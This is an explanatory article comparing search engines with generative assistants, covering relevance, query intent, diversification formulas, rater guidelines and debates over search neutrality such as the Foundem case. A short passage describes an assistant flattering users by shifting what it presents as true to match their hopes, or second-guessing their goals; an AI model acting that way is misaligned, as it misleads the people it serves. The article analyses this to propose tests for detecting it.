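# Which search-engine norms of relevance and neutrality should apply to generative assistants

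## How a search engine and a generative assistant answer the same question

A search engine returns a ranked list of web pages in response to a query. A generative assistant writes the answer itself, sometimes after searching the web, using a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Users, companies, courts and regulators have come to judge search engines by a handful of norms. A search engine should return what the searcher wants to find, rank results without favouritism, keep advertising separate from results, show where information comes from, and remove little. People now ask generative assistants the same questions, but these norms developed for a different kind of product.

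Assistants reach the public in two forms. *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes chatbots such as ChatGPT from generative search features, which are summaries on the results pages of ordinary search engines. Google's AI Overviews, which the company says reach more than two billion people, appear above a list of links, whereas a chatbot's answer usually appears alone.

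*Speech Engines* (Grimmelmann, 2014), a law review article on how the law should treat search, includes "Is it safe to breastfeed on Sudafed?" among the sample queries it uses to show why search matters to people far from a doctor. Sudafed is a decongestant whose active ingredient is pseudoephedrine. According to the US National Library of Medicine database that Grimmelmann cites, the drug is safe for the baby, but nursing mothers may want to avoid it because it can cause irritability and reduce their milk. A good reply therefore includes both the safety information and the caveat, and a search engine and a generative assistant can lose the caveat in different places.

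### From crawl to results page

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Google's guide to how Search works describes three stages. The first is crawling, in which automated programs fetch pages, discovering them mainly by following links from known pages. Google's software determines which sites to visit, how often, and how many pages to fetch from each. Site owners can block crawlers with a robots.txt file or by putting their pages behind a login. If the medical database did either, nothing in the results would show a searcher that it was missing.

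The software then indexes the pages. It analyses each page's text, titles and images, groups pages with similar content, and picks one from each group that results may show. If several health sites carry the same leaflet on pseudoephedrine, this choice largely determines which of them a searcher sees. The software also records signals such as the page's language and the country it serves. A page can follow all of Google's rules and still be left out of the index.

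When a query arrives, the search engine finds matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. Google does not accept payment for a higher ranking, but the order still reflects the company's judgement about what people who type those words want. Searchers see the order but not how the factors were weighted.

A search engine returns a page of organic results, which its ranking system chose and nobody paid for, along with advertisements. Each organic result shows a link, an address and a line or two of text. Since 2007 Google has also mixed in maps, images and news, so the plain list of ten links is a somewhat idealised picture. Even so, a mother who searches for Sudafed can see which sites are listed and in what order. She can skip a forum in favour of the medical database, open three pages, and notice that only one of them mentions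 milk supply. It is up to her to read and compare the sources and decide which to believe, but she can't consider pages that were left off the list.

### From question to written answer

An assistant may or may not search the web before it answers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT may start a search based on the question, or the user can select search manually. Without a search, the model writes from what it learned in training, and the user has no retrieved pages to check.

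Google faces a related choice about whether to show an overview. It explains in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that overviews should appear where they add something to ordinary results and where it has high confidence in their quality, and that it tries to withhold them on highly sensitive or dangerous topics. Google does not publish the thresholds, so Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested when overviews appeared by sending it 55,393 trending queries from a US location over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries, 64.7% of those phrased as questions, and 55.5% of questions beginning with "is", like the one about Sudafed. Health queries drew an overview 26.6% of the time and political ones 7.5%. Half the queries concerned sport and only 278 concerned health, so the study is better evidence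 that Google treats topics differently than of how often a nursing mother would see an overview.

The system then rewrites the question. In what Google calls "query fan-out", the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. Google's example is a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might produce separate searches for the best herbicides, for removal without chemicals and for prevention. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically turns the user's question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers. For the Sudafed question, the queries might be "pseudoephedrine in breast milk", "decongestants while nursing" and "pseudoephedrine milk supply". If the model never generates the last of these, the answer can include the caveat about milk supply only if a page found another way mentions it. Search engine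 users choose their own words and can change them when the results disappoint, but an assistant's user can read the whole answer without learning which queries the model chose.

Google's ranking systems then retrieve pages from the same index that serves ordinary search, and the model writes its answer from those pages, a technique known as grounding. A page can be used only if it is eligible to appear with a text excerpt and its site is included in the generative features. In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a switch that lets owners withdraw from those features without affecting their ordinary ranking. A clinic's page on breastfeeding could therefore rank third in the list but be missing from the answer above it because the clinic opted out, and the reader would have no way of knowing this.

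The system selects which of the retrieved pages to cite. The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected cited a median of eight pages, or eleven on health topics. Of the cited domains, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, so the researchers infer that the system selects sources by a mechanism distinct from Google's ranking. Fan-out may explain part of the gap, since a page that ranks well for "pseudoephedrine milk supply" need not rank well for the original question. Under either explanation, the results listed below an overview are a poor guide to its sources. On the researchers' credibility scale from 0 to 1, cited domains averaged 0.732 and first-page results averaged 0.611, but the scale covered only about 60% of the cited pages and under half of the first-page links.

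A generative assistant combines several sources into one written answer, a step called synthesis that a search engine leaves to the searcher. Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search* quotes Ryen White of Microsoft Research as observing that ranked lists suit human limits, whereas a model could process hundreds or thousands of documents without needing them in order. For a website, the difference between second and fifth place may therefore matter less than whether the model uses the page and what it takes from it. The same eight pages could support either "Safe for the baby, though it may reduce your milk" or "generally considered safe in moderation." The developer shaped the model's tendencies in training but did not choose either sentence in advance, and the reader sees only the one the model writes.

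Companies that build generative assistants also choose when to cite sources and where to put the links. Google has said that it trains AI Mode, its chatbot-style search page, to determine when an answer should include a link. In May 2026 the company announced that its answers would carry more links near the text they support, as Search Engine Journal reported in *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. ChatGPT collects its sources behind a button. Readers can check a word like "safe" more easily when the link is beside it than when they have to match a list of sources to the claims themselves. Even then, the linked page may not support the claim. Xu and colleagues judged 11% of the claims in overviews unsupported by the pages cited.

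Rules about the assistant's behaviour apply at all these steps. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025), written for the research group AI Forensics, divides them into two kinds. In "moderating behaviour", developers select training data, adjust the model with human feedback and write general guidelines for it, mostly before anyone asks a question. In "moderating content", they add filters, blockers and background instructions to a model already in use.

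Google sets a higher bar for sources on topics where bad information could damage someone's health or finances, and for many such queries its overview tells people to seek expert advice or verify what they read. In the answer to the Sudafed question, "Talk to your doctor" might therefore come from the medical database or from a standing rule for medicine questions, and readers can't tell which from the screen. Search engines also have rules about which pages to demote or remove, but those rules don't change the pages' wording.

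### Conduit, editor, adviser

Lawyers were arguing about search engines' discretion well before search engines began writing answers. Grimmelmann sorts the argument into three accounts of what a search engine is.

On the conduit account, a search engine exists to carry websites' speech to an audience and should otherwise not interfere. Supporters of this account compare results to a map, which can be accurate or inaccurate, and call departures from accuracy "bias". Adam Raff, whose specialised search site Foundem fell in Google's rankings, made this kind of argument in 2009 when he said that Google had made his company disappear from the internet. On the editor account, a search engine's rankings are its own speech, which the Constitution protects in the United States. Choosing what to rank first is like choosing a newspaper's front page, and there is no correct ranking. A federal court took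 this view in 2003, when it dismissed a complaint from the company Search King about its lowered score. Google has used both accounts. One of its lawyers called its evaluation of websites "entirely subjective" in 2006, but in 2012, facing a defamation claim over its automatic search suggestions, the company attributed them to "several objective factors".

Grimmelmann objects that both accounts treat users as a passive audience for somebody else's speech. He proposes a third, in which the search engine is an adviser. It takes the user's description of what she wants, researches it for her, and recommends which sites to visit.

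Access means that people can consult good search engines. It is mostly a demand on governments, which restrict access when they order links deleted, and it also denies any website a right to the top place, since such a right would override what other searchers prefer. Loyalty is a demand on the search engine. Drawing on the law that binds agents to act for their clients, Grimmelmann derives four duties:

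- keep conflicts of interest out of the results;
- do not knowingly return results worse than the engine could give;
- do not misuse the queries that people type;
- do not conceal important facts about how the results come about.

Users can waive these duties by giving informed consent. A company breaches them if it provides a ranking it knows most users would reject, because doing so deceives users, but a ranking that merely turns out badly is not a breach.

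The conduit account fits an assistant worst, since an assistant uses other people's pages as material and often makes it unnecessary for the reader to visit them. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on organic results by 38%. Only the account's concern for the interests of the people who wrote the material still applies, and they may now object to missing credit or a garbled summary rather than a low rank.

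The editor account is stronger for assistants than for search engines. Grimmelmann could answer it by pointing out that people read a results page to reach the websites behind it, but that reply fails when the user came for the written answer itself. Still, newspaper readers can learn the paper's slant and allow for it, whereas an assistant writes a new answer for each person. Google also disclaims an editorial voice for AI Mode, which it designed to avoid responses that seem to take a position on a disputed topic. And the account offers little help to a user who gets a misleading answer about Sudafed, since its only remedy is to try another service.

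The remaining comparison, the adviser, describes the relationship best, because someone explains a need and a better-informed party looks into it and reports back. But it fits imperfectly in three ways. First, Grimmelmann's ideal adviser finds the information and then "steps aside", leaving the user to decide what to do with it, while an assistant reads the information itself and gives the user a conclusion. Grimmelmann anticipated this problem when Google's Eric Schmidt spoke in 2007 of answering questions like "What job shall I take?", commenting that such advice becomes a command.

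Loyalty is also harder to apply, because it depends on what the company knows. People at the company wrote the rule about recommending a doctor, so one can ask whether they wrote it for the user's sake or to limit the company's liability. But nobody there knew that a particular answer would leave out milk supply. Finally, the account leaves out bystanders. Grimmelmann concedes that, on all three accounts, a person who searches for how to build a hydrogen bomb and finds it has received good service.

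The adviser account is still the best starting point, provided that loyalty covers both the choice of pages and the content of the answer, and that harm to other people counts separately.

### Four questions for each norm

The test applied to each norm from here on is this reference's own device, built on the adviser account. It consists of four questions.

1. Whom does the norm protect: the person asking, the websites, competitors and advertisers, or bystanders?
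2. Which feature of search did it rely on?
3. Does an assistant keep that feature? A chatbot and a summary above a list of links may call for different answers.
4. If the feature has gone, what could do the same work?

By convention, a search engine does not vouch for the pages it lists. This protects the operator, which could not check billions of pages, and searchers, who would otherwise have far fewer pages to search. The convention relied on each page having a visible publisher and appearing next to others that may contradict it. An assistant's "yes, it is safe" has neither property. To compensate, the operator might check every statement against the retrieved pages before the answer appears, or accept responsibility for what the assistant says. Where no safeguard is good enough, the operator can show the list of pages instead of an answer, as Google designed AI Mode to do for some queries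 from people who may be at risk of harming themselves.

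## Relevance and the intent behind a query

A page can match a query by being about the right subject or by being useful for what the person is trying to do. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for the contractors who rate the company's search results, includes an example of a page that does only the first. For the query "is egg salad healthy", a recipe with no nutritional information is about egg salad but doesn't help answer the question. Google tells raters not to treat it as a reasonable result, even though the searcher may want a recipe next.

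Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2015), in *Search Result Diversification*, a survey of research on ambiguous queries, describe relevance as covering both topicality and usefulness as the user perceives them, so a search engine can only estimate it. Usefulness is what matters to the searcher, so relevance here means how well a page or answer serves the purpose behind a query, and a topical match is only evidence of it.

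A query's intent is the purpose behind it. Early research on retrieval assumed that people search because they want information. Broder (2002), in *A taxonomy of web search*, drew on his work at the search engine AltaVista to distinguish three kinds of intent. Someone with a navigational intent wants to reach a particular site, such as Compaq's. Someone with an informational intent wants to learn something, for example about Scoville heat units. Someone with a transactional intent wants to do something through the web, such as shopping or downloading a file.

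From 3,190 usable replies to a 2001 pop-up survey of AltaVista users, Broder estimated that 39% of searches were informational, 36% transactional and about 25% navigational. When he classified 400 logged queries himself, he got 48%, 30% and 20%. The proportions are rough, because only about a tenth of the people who saw the survey answered it and Broder called inferring intent from a query "usually a wild guess". By both methods, though, fewer than half of searches were informational.

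The three intents call for different results. A navigational query usually has one right answer. Transactional results are hard to grade, because the price of the goods or the speed of the service is often unavailable to a search engine. Nearly 15% of the survey's respondents wanted a collection of links on their topic rather than the single best site, so even an accurate written answer would not give them what they wanted.

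### Ranking by probability

The classic rule for ordering results, the probability ranking principle, is to put the documents most likely to be relevant first. Robertson (1977) showed in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (information retrieval) that this rule is justified only under certain assumptions. He identified the main problem as judging each document independently of the rest.

Santos and colleagues set out two assumptions behind the rule. The search engine must estimate each document's probability of relevance accurately and with certainty, and that probability must not depend on the other documents in the list. Ambiguous queries undermine the first assumption, since the engine may rank results for the wrong meaning. Repetition undermines the second, since someone who has just read which country Mount Fuji is in gains nothing from another page that gives the same fact. Relevance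 also comes in degrees, and Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, concluded that no single principle could replace both ranking by degree of relevance and ranking by probability of relevance.

An assistant also has to guess what the user wants. But if the top search result reflects the wrong meaning of a query, the searcher can look at the second, whereas a chatbot's user may have only one answer.

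### Grading whether a result met the need

Google's current rater guidelines date from 11 September 2025 and run to 182 pages. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 16,000 people, all employed by outside vendors, have applied them or their predecessors. Raters see a query and a location. They grade page quality separately from "Needs Met", which is how helpful the result is to people who type that query. Google's categories of intent resemble Broder's, with an extra one for people who want to visit a place in person.

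| Needs Met grade | What earns it | One of Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The specific result that almost everyone typing the query wants | "what country is mount fuji in": a box with the correct answer |
| Highly Meets | A very helpful result for any reasonable reading | "invasive species": a good summary of what they are |
| Moderately Meets | A helpful result that fits less well | "where is virginia in the us": its neighbouring states, but no map |
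| Slightly Meets | A less helpful result, or a helpful one for an unlikely reading | "hot dog": a page about an obscure 1984 film |
| Fails to Meet | A result that helps almost nobody | "tooth loss five years old": a page about pike |

Most queries cannot have a Fully Meets result. Google notes that "Should I invest in Starbucks stock" has no single answer on which everyone would agree, even though it is phrased as a yes-or-no question. To earn Highly Meets, an informational page must be accurate as well as satisfying, and a medical page must reflect expert consensus unless the user is clearly looking for an alternative view. Google also warns that short answers can mislead on subjects such as health. A bare "yes" to the question about breastfeeding on Sudafed would mislead because it omits the possible effect on milk supply.

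Google combines ratings across a sample of queries into a score from 0 to 100, which it calls "information satisfaction". No single rating moves a page up or down. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in 2023 that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. One bad answer to a nursing mother would therefore barely change it.

Google extends the same scale to written answers. Raters already judged information boxes on the results page by their content alone when most users would not click further. The September 2025 edition of the guidelines added examples of AI Overviews, and Google said its overall guidance had not changed, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

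The scale suits a written answer to the question about Mount Fuji, but it works less well for ambiguous queries. A search result can be rated Highly Meets for serving one reasonable reading of a query, because other results can serve the rest and Google wants the set to be diverse. A chatbot's answer appears alone, so it could get a high rating without helping the many users who meant something else.

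### Covering several meanings

Santos and colleagues report that about 16% of web queries are ambiguous, and three separate studies roughly agree on that figure. "Bond", for example, could mean a debt security or a fictional spy. Many more queries are underspecified. "James Bond" has one clear meaning, but the searcher might want the books or the films. Adding words does not always remove ambiguity. One of the studies, an analysis of a 2006 query log, found many ambiguous queries of more than one word.

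Search engines respond to ambiguous queries by diversifying, which means choosing results that cover several meanings. A simple method is to give each meaning a share of the page equal to its share of users. *Diversifying Search Results* (Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2009) explains why this works badly. If 60% of people who type "Flash" mean the software, six of the ten results on a proportional page would be about it. Once the first result has led those people to the official Adobe site, the other five software results add little.

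Agrawal and colleagues instead choose the set of results that maximises the probability that an average user finds at least one useful page:

P(S|q) = Σ_c P(c|q) × [1 − Π_{d in S} (1 − V(d|q,c))]

Here q is the query, S is the set of results, P(c|q) is the share of users who intend meaning c, and V(d|q,c) is the probability that document d satisfies such a user. The product is the probability that no document in S satisfies that user. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one does, and the sum weights each meaning by its share of users.

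Suppose that "mercury" means the planet for 50% of users, the metal for 30% and the singer for 20%, and that each page satisfies 80% of the people who want its subject. (Google also uses this word as an example, with the planet and the chemical element as common meanings, but the percentages here are invented.) The method picks pages one at a time, each time choosing the page that would satisfy the most additional users. A first page about the planet satisfies 40% of all users. A second would add only 8%, so the method next picks a page about the metal, which adds 24%, and then one about the singer, which adds 16%. Together, these three pages satisfy 80% of users, while three pages about the planet would satisfy just under 50%.

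A diversified ranking can still put a second page about a common meaning ahead of the first page about a rarer one. If each page satisfied only half its intended readers, a second page about the planet would satisfy another 12.5% of all readers and the first about the singer only 10%, so the singer would drop to fourth.

In tests, the method outscored three commercial search engines. But Agrawal and colleagues had adapted the scoring to reward diversity, so the result is stronger evidence that the method achieves its stated aim than that users preferred the lists.

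The order of the results matters as well. Chapelle, Metzler and Zhang proposed a way to score it in *Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance* (2009). Their measure assumes that people read down a list until something satisfies them. A user who succeeds at the first result counts as 1, at the second as 1/2 and at the third as 1/3. If every page fully satisfies the people who want its subject, a list with the planet first, the metal second and the singer third serves everyone by rank 3 and scores:

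0.5 + 0.3/2 + 0.2/3 = 0.72

An answer about the planet alone serves half the users and scores 0.5.

### Guessing, covering or asking

An assistant could also ask which mercury the user means. We can assign a good answer a value of 1 and a wrong one 0, and subtract c for the time and patience the question takes. Asking is then worth 1 − c, while guessing the most common meaning is worth p, the share of users who intend it. Asking is therefore better when c is below 1 − p, which is 0.5 if half of users intend that meaning. If 95% of users meant the planet, c would have to be below 0.05.

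This rule favours questions too much because it treats a wrong guess as a total loss. Someone who wanted the metal will see at once that the answer is about a planet and can type "the metal". If having to make that correction reduces the value of the answer by r, guessing is worth 1 − (1 − p)r, and asking is better only when c, the reduction from asking a question, is below (1 − p)r. For "mercury", a question must therefore reduce the value by less than half as much as a correction does.

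The assistant could also write a sentence about each meaning, starting with the most common. If reading on to the second and third sentences lowers the answer's value as much as moving down a list does under reciprocal rank, the answer's average value is 0.72. Asking the user which meaning they intend is then better only if the question lowers the value by less than 0.28. Skipping a sentence probably lowers the value less than moving down a list does under reciprocal rank. If the answer is still worth 0.9 to people who want the metal and 0.8 to people who want the singer, its average value is 0.93, and asking is better only if it lowers the value by less than 0.07.

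An assistant has more reason to ask a clarifying question when the user would not notice a wrong guess. Someone who asks when a tax return is due, without naming a country, may accept a date that applies somewhere else. That answer would be almost useless to them, and listing every country's deadline would be absurd, so an assistant with no information about the user's location should ask. Clarifying questions are less necessary for a summary above a list of links than for a chatbot, because a user who meant something else may still find it in the results below.

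### When the wording misleads

A query can have a clear meaning and still lead to a bad answer. "Who invented stairs" rests on the false premise that somebody did. Google describes the user's intent as finding out about the origin of stairs, and it gives a failing rating to a result that credits a man named Werner Bösendörfer with inventing them in 1948. For "mentos and coke death", which refers to an internet rumour, Google gives a rating of Highly Meets to a fact-checking page that explains why the story is false.

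Serving a user's intent therefore includes correcting false premises. This matters more in a written answer than in a list of results, because an assistant that accepts the premise that someone invented stairs may give only the bogus inventor's name. After correcting the premise, the assistant should also address the subject, since "Nobody invented stairs" is a poor reply to someone who wanted their history.

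A leading question suggests the answer that the person expects or hopes for. "Sudafed is fine while breastfeeding, isn't it?" invites the answer that it is safe, and "Isn't Sudafed dangerous while breastfeeding?" invites the answer that it isn't. Both people need to know that the drug is safe for the baby and may reduce milk supply, so an assistant should tell them both facts, though it may reasonably address a different worry first in each case.

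Sometimes a literal answer would not help. The address "www.netflix.coom" doesn't work, so Google gives its top grade to the real Netflix site. A list of symptoms does answer "What are the symptoms of a heart attack?", but Google mentions this query as one that a person might ask at a critical moment. Even if only a few of the people asking have chest pain, a sentence telling them to call emergency services could save a life and takes everyone else a few seconds to read. It is worth including for the same reason that a list about mercury includes the singer, but the stakes are much higher.

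The same reasoning does not justify every addition. Google says the emergency number is not a reasonable result for the query "lewis county non emergency number", and warns that ignoring important words frustrates users. That user had said the matter was not urgent, whereas the user who asked about heart attacks had not said whether it was.

An assistant that tries to serve a user's intent can end up flattering the user, by changing what it presents as true to suit what they hope to hear. It can also second-guess them, by replacing their goal with one that its developer or the model rates as better.

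One way to detect second-guessing is to ask whether the user, after seeing the change, would agree that it came closer to what she wanted. The person who got the wrong Lewis County number would not. This test misses flattery, which users may welcome, but one can detect flattery by reversing the slant of the question and checking whether the facts in the answer change. An assistant that gave everyone the emergency number would pass this second test despite second-guessing its users.

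Google's accuracy requirement guards against flattery, which a score based only on users' approval would not do. The exception for people who clearly want an alternative viewpoint needs more care in an assistant. A search engine can list a page by people who hold the view without endorsing it. An assistant can do something similar by explaining the view and attributing it to the people who hold it.

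### How wording changes generated answers

A user's phrasing can affect whether a written answer appears. Xu and colleagues found that Google showed AI Overviews far more often for questions than for other queries, although the questions may also have differed in subject.

The phrasing of a query may also affect which sources a system uses. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 300 queries about consumer electronics to Google and four AI systems: GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Perplexity Sonar Pro. A third of the queries sought information, a third compared products and a third concerned a purchase. Newer models have appeared since the study.

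For purchase queries, 52–68% of the AI systems' citations were to companies' own sites. For comparison queries, 59–86% were to independent media and review sites, while Google drew 41% of its results from social platforms. Google's mix of sources also changed much less with intent. Some of the AI systems' variation may serve users well, since a person ready to buy headphones needs a shop. But an undecided shopper who types "buy" could get an answer that relies mostly on sellers. Even with web access, Claude 4.5 Sonnet at first returned no links for most informational and transactional queries unless the prompt explicitly told it to search.

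Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a question's form in an experiment with GPT-4o. They retrieved short extracts from web pages for queries such as "top 10 family law firms in Toronto" and asked the model to rank the candidates. They then gave it the same extracts, asked which of each pair was better, and built a second ranking from the number of wins. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.911 between the two rankings for well-known subjects, such as popular cars, but only 0.556 for obscure ones. Without ties, 0.556 means the rankings disagree on about 22% of pairs. Someone who asks for a list of law firms and someone who asks which of two is better could therefore get conflicting advice from the same evidence.

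The order of the extracts also mattered. Shuffling them moved obscure candidates by an average of 4.15 places and well-known ones by 2.30. The researchers call the effect on well-known candidates mild, but two places is a noticeable change in a top ten. When they told the model to use only the extracts and ignore what it had learned in training, the shifts fell to 0.46 and 1.52 places, and tau for obscure candidates rose to 0.689. A developer could add that instruction to every request, but the answers would then depend even more on which pages the search found.

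## What neutrality in ranking can mean

In June 2006, the British price comparison site Foundem fell from the top three places in Google's results to somewhere in the 70s, according to *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2024), a philosophy paper about search engines. The BBC's *The couple who took on Google and cost the tech giant £2bn* attributes the fall to an automatic spam filter, which penalised the site for queries such as "price comparison". Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it highly. Its founders, Adam and Shivaun Raff, needed the traffic because they earned a fee when visitors clicked through to other websites. They were still asking Google to lift the penalty in December 2008, when a television programme named Foundem the best price comparison site in the UK. Google restored the site by hand at the end of 2009, but the Raffs closed it in 2016.

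Adam Raff proposed a principle of "search neutrality" in *Search, but You May Not Find* (2009), a New York Times opinion article. He modelled it on network neutrality, which forbids internet providers to discriminate among online services. He wrote that search results should be "comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance". He accused Google of covertly penalising legitimate sites, and of placing its own price comparisons, maps, news and videos at or near the top without putting them through the algorithms that ranked everyone else's.

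The European Commission began investigating Google in 2010 and fined it €2.4 billion in 2017 for promoting its own comparison shopping service and demoting those of its rivals. Google lost its final appeal in 2024. In July 2026, a Stockholm court awarded the comparison site PriceRunner nearly $2 billion in damages over the same kind of favouritism (Digital Journal, *Swedish court orders Google pay nearly $2 bn*, 2026).

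None of this shows why a spam filter caught Foundem in 2006. Google says the European judgment covers only how it showed product results from 2008 to 2017, and Adam Raff told the BBC that Google was not a serious player in online shopping when Foundem launched. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Real Reason Foundem Foundered* disputes the popular account that Google's anticompetitive conduct destroyed the company. The original penalty may have been an honest mistake, and whether such a mistake can violate neutrality depends on how neutrality is defined.

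### Eight proposed meanings

In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, Grimmelmann (2010) found eight meanings of neutrality in the arguments of Raff and other campaigners, and concluded that none would be a sound basis for regulation. The table draws on the summary in The Technium's *No Search Neutrality, Please*.

| Principle | What a search engine would have to do | Grimmelmann's objection |
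|---|---|---|
| Equality | Make no distinctions among websites | People use search engines because they make distinctions. |
| Objectivity | Return only correct results | Searchers have different goals, so no ranking is correct for all of them. Yahoo's high ranking of Foundem was only Yahoo's opinion. |
| Bias | Avoid distorting the information landscape | The web is already commercial and full of spam. A search engine that added no values of its own would reproduce those faults. |
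| Traffic | Keep sending visitors to sites that depend on them | No site has a right to its old position, and a search engine may revise its view of what users want. |
| Relevance | Maximise users' satisfaction with the results | Search engines already compete to do this, and outsiders can hardly prove that one has failed. |
| Self-interest | Avoid trading on its own account | The danger is real, but established law on disclosing commercial ties already addresses it. |
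| Transparency | Publish its ranking algorithms | Spammers would exploit a public algorithm. Regulators given private access would struggle to evaluate it. |
| Manipulation | Rank by general rules and never adjust a single site | A search engine has to close loopholes quickly and punish the sites that exploit them. |

Some of these objections defeat the principle itself. No ranking can treat every site alike, because only one page can come first. The objection to relevance is weaker, because it is only a reason not to write the principle into law. A company can pursue an aim that a regulator could not enforce, and Google already has thousands of raters grading how well its results meet users' needs. Grimmelmann concedes most of the campaigners' point about self-interest, citing a report that the Chinese search engine Baidu demoted websites unless they bought advertisements.

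In *Some Thoughts on Antitrust, Neutrality, and Universal Search* (2012), Grimmelmann returned to the subject and considered treating neutrality as a fair process instead of a fair result. In a strict version, engineers would have to change the algorithm without knowing which sites would gain or lose. He thinks this is a bad idea because of cases like DecorMyEyes, a glasses seller that deliberately provoked furious reviews because the attention raised its ranking. Google responded with a change aimed at such sites, which the strict rule would have prohibited. The rule would also have prevented Google from restoring Foundem by hand.

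A decade before Grimmelmann's essay, *Shaping the web* (Introna and Nissenbaum, 2000) argued that ranking raises political issues as well as technical ones. It found that search engines systematically favoured some kinds of sites over others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. Search engines of the time relied heavily on links from other pages, or backlinks, as evidence of relevance. Pages featuring dominant voices tend to attract more backlinks than pages featuring minority voices, even when the dominant pages are less relevant. A small site could therefore rank low without anyone at the search engine intending it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality* summarises the pair's fear that "popular, wealthy, and powerful sites" would overwhelm the rest.

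Grimmelmann's point about bias partly supports Introna and Nissenbaum, since a search engine that only mirrors the web's links also mirrors its inequalities. But he trusts search engines to correct for this, while they wanted public oversight and full disclosure of ranking rules. Granka, who was working at Google while studying at Stanford, replied in *The Politics of Search* (2010) that full disclosure would help spammers more than searchers. She added that it would let search engines copy one another, so that a site that ranked badly on one would rank badly on all. Yahoo's separate ranking did help Foundem, but not much, because "everyone's using Google", as Shivaun Raff put it.

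Goldman (2006), in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, accepts that search engines are biased and argues that this bias benefits users. He argues that the way an operator chooses and weights ranking factors reflects its judgement about which content is valuable. If he is right that every ranking contains such judgements, a neutral ranking may be impossible.

### Why full neutrality is impossible

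Phillips-Brown defines neutrality relative to a system's aim. Suppose the law requires an agency to distribute vaccines to save the most lives, and the agency withholds them from provinces governed by a party it dislikes. The agency is not neutral, because a political value outside the law's aim has influenced its decisions. Sending more vaccine to the provinces with the most disease would be unequal but neutral.

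The argument about search runs as follows:

1. A search engine is neutral only if no value external to its aim plays a role in how it ranks pages.
2. Its aim is to return relevant results.
3. Relevance has several dimensions, and one page can do better than another on some of them and worse on others.
4. For at least some searches, relevance itself favours no particular weighting of those dimensions.
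5. A search engine needs a weighting to rank such pages.
6. Some other value must therefore help to choose the weighting, so the search engine is not neutral.

Under the first premise, whether Google treated Foundem neutrally depends on why it penalized the site. If the spam filter's designers cared only about relevance and misjudged the site, Google made an error but remained neutral. If Google had imposed the same penalty to protect its own shopping service, it would have breached neutrality. Searchers would have seen the same results page in both cases.

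Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, endorsed the second premise when he told the US Congress in 2018 that relevant information was the company's "true north".

To support the third and fourth, Phillips-Brown compares two pages that might answer the query "hurricane". One explains in detail how hurricanes form, and also covers forest fires and Hurricane Hortense, a storm with a low death toll. The other has little on how hurricanes form but covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative about hurricanes themselves, but the second does better on popularity, since people discuss Katrina far more than Hortense, and on similarity, since tornadoes resemble hurricanes more than forest fires do.

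Suppose the detailed page scores 9 out of 10 for informativeness, 2 for popularity and 3 for similarity, while the Katrina page scores 4, 9 and 7. With equal weights, the Katrina page ranks higher, by 6.7 to 4.7. If informativeness counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the detailed page ranks higher, by 6.4 to 5.6. An engineer can't determine the right weights by analyzing what "relevant" means.

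Some philosophers deny that having several dimensions can make things incomparable, and would say that one of the two pages must be more relevant overall or that they must tie. Phillips-Brown assumes the more common view, that it can, but needs this to be true only for some queries. He can therefore conclude that one such query prevents a search engine from being fully neutral, but not that every ranking is a matter of taste. Grimmelmann gives "4263 feet in meters" as an example of a query with an objectively correct result.

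### Whether the searcher's purpose settles the weighting

One could object that relevance always depends on the searcher's purpose, which fixes the weights. Phillips-Brown illustrates this with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest who wanted to reform Sutton asked why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "that's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, while Sutton explained why he chose banks. If both men typed the question into a search engine, the priest would need pages about Sutton's character and motives, and Sutton would need pages about the money and the risk of prison.

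Phillips-Brown accepts this and revises the fourth premise to say that some purposes do not determine the weighting. He imagines a child who searches for hurricanes out of curiosity, with no particular question in mind. Even a search engine that could read her mind would find no preference for learning about Katrina over learning about air pressure.

The reply works, but its practical importance depends on how many searches are like the child's. If someone wants a particular company's website, that purpose determines which result should rank first. The AltaVista users who told Broder they wanted a collection of links, however, probably meant to explore.

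Knowing one child's purpose perfectly would not be enough to rank the pages either, because a search engine ranks them for everyone who types the same word. Even if each person's purpose determines the best weighting for that person, relevance does not determine how much attention the ranking should give to people with a rarer purpose.

Phillips-Brown argues that picking a weighting at random does not exclude outside values, using the example of a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If the newspaper draws one of the six names, each candidate has an equal chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it first tosses a coin to choose the party and then draws a name from that party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican a one-in-eight chance. The newspaper can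 be neutral between candidates or between parties but not both, and it has to choose before it draws. A search engine that randomised its results would likewise have to decide what to randomise over.

### Influences that neutrality can still exclude

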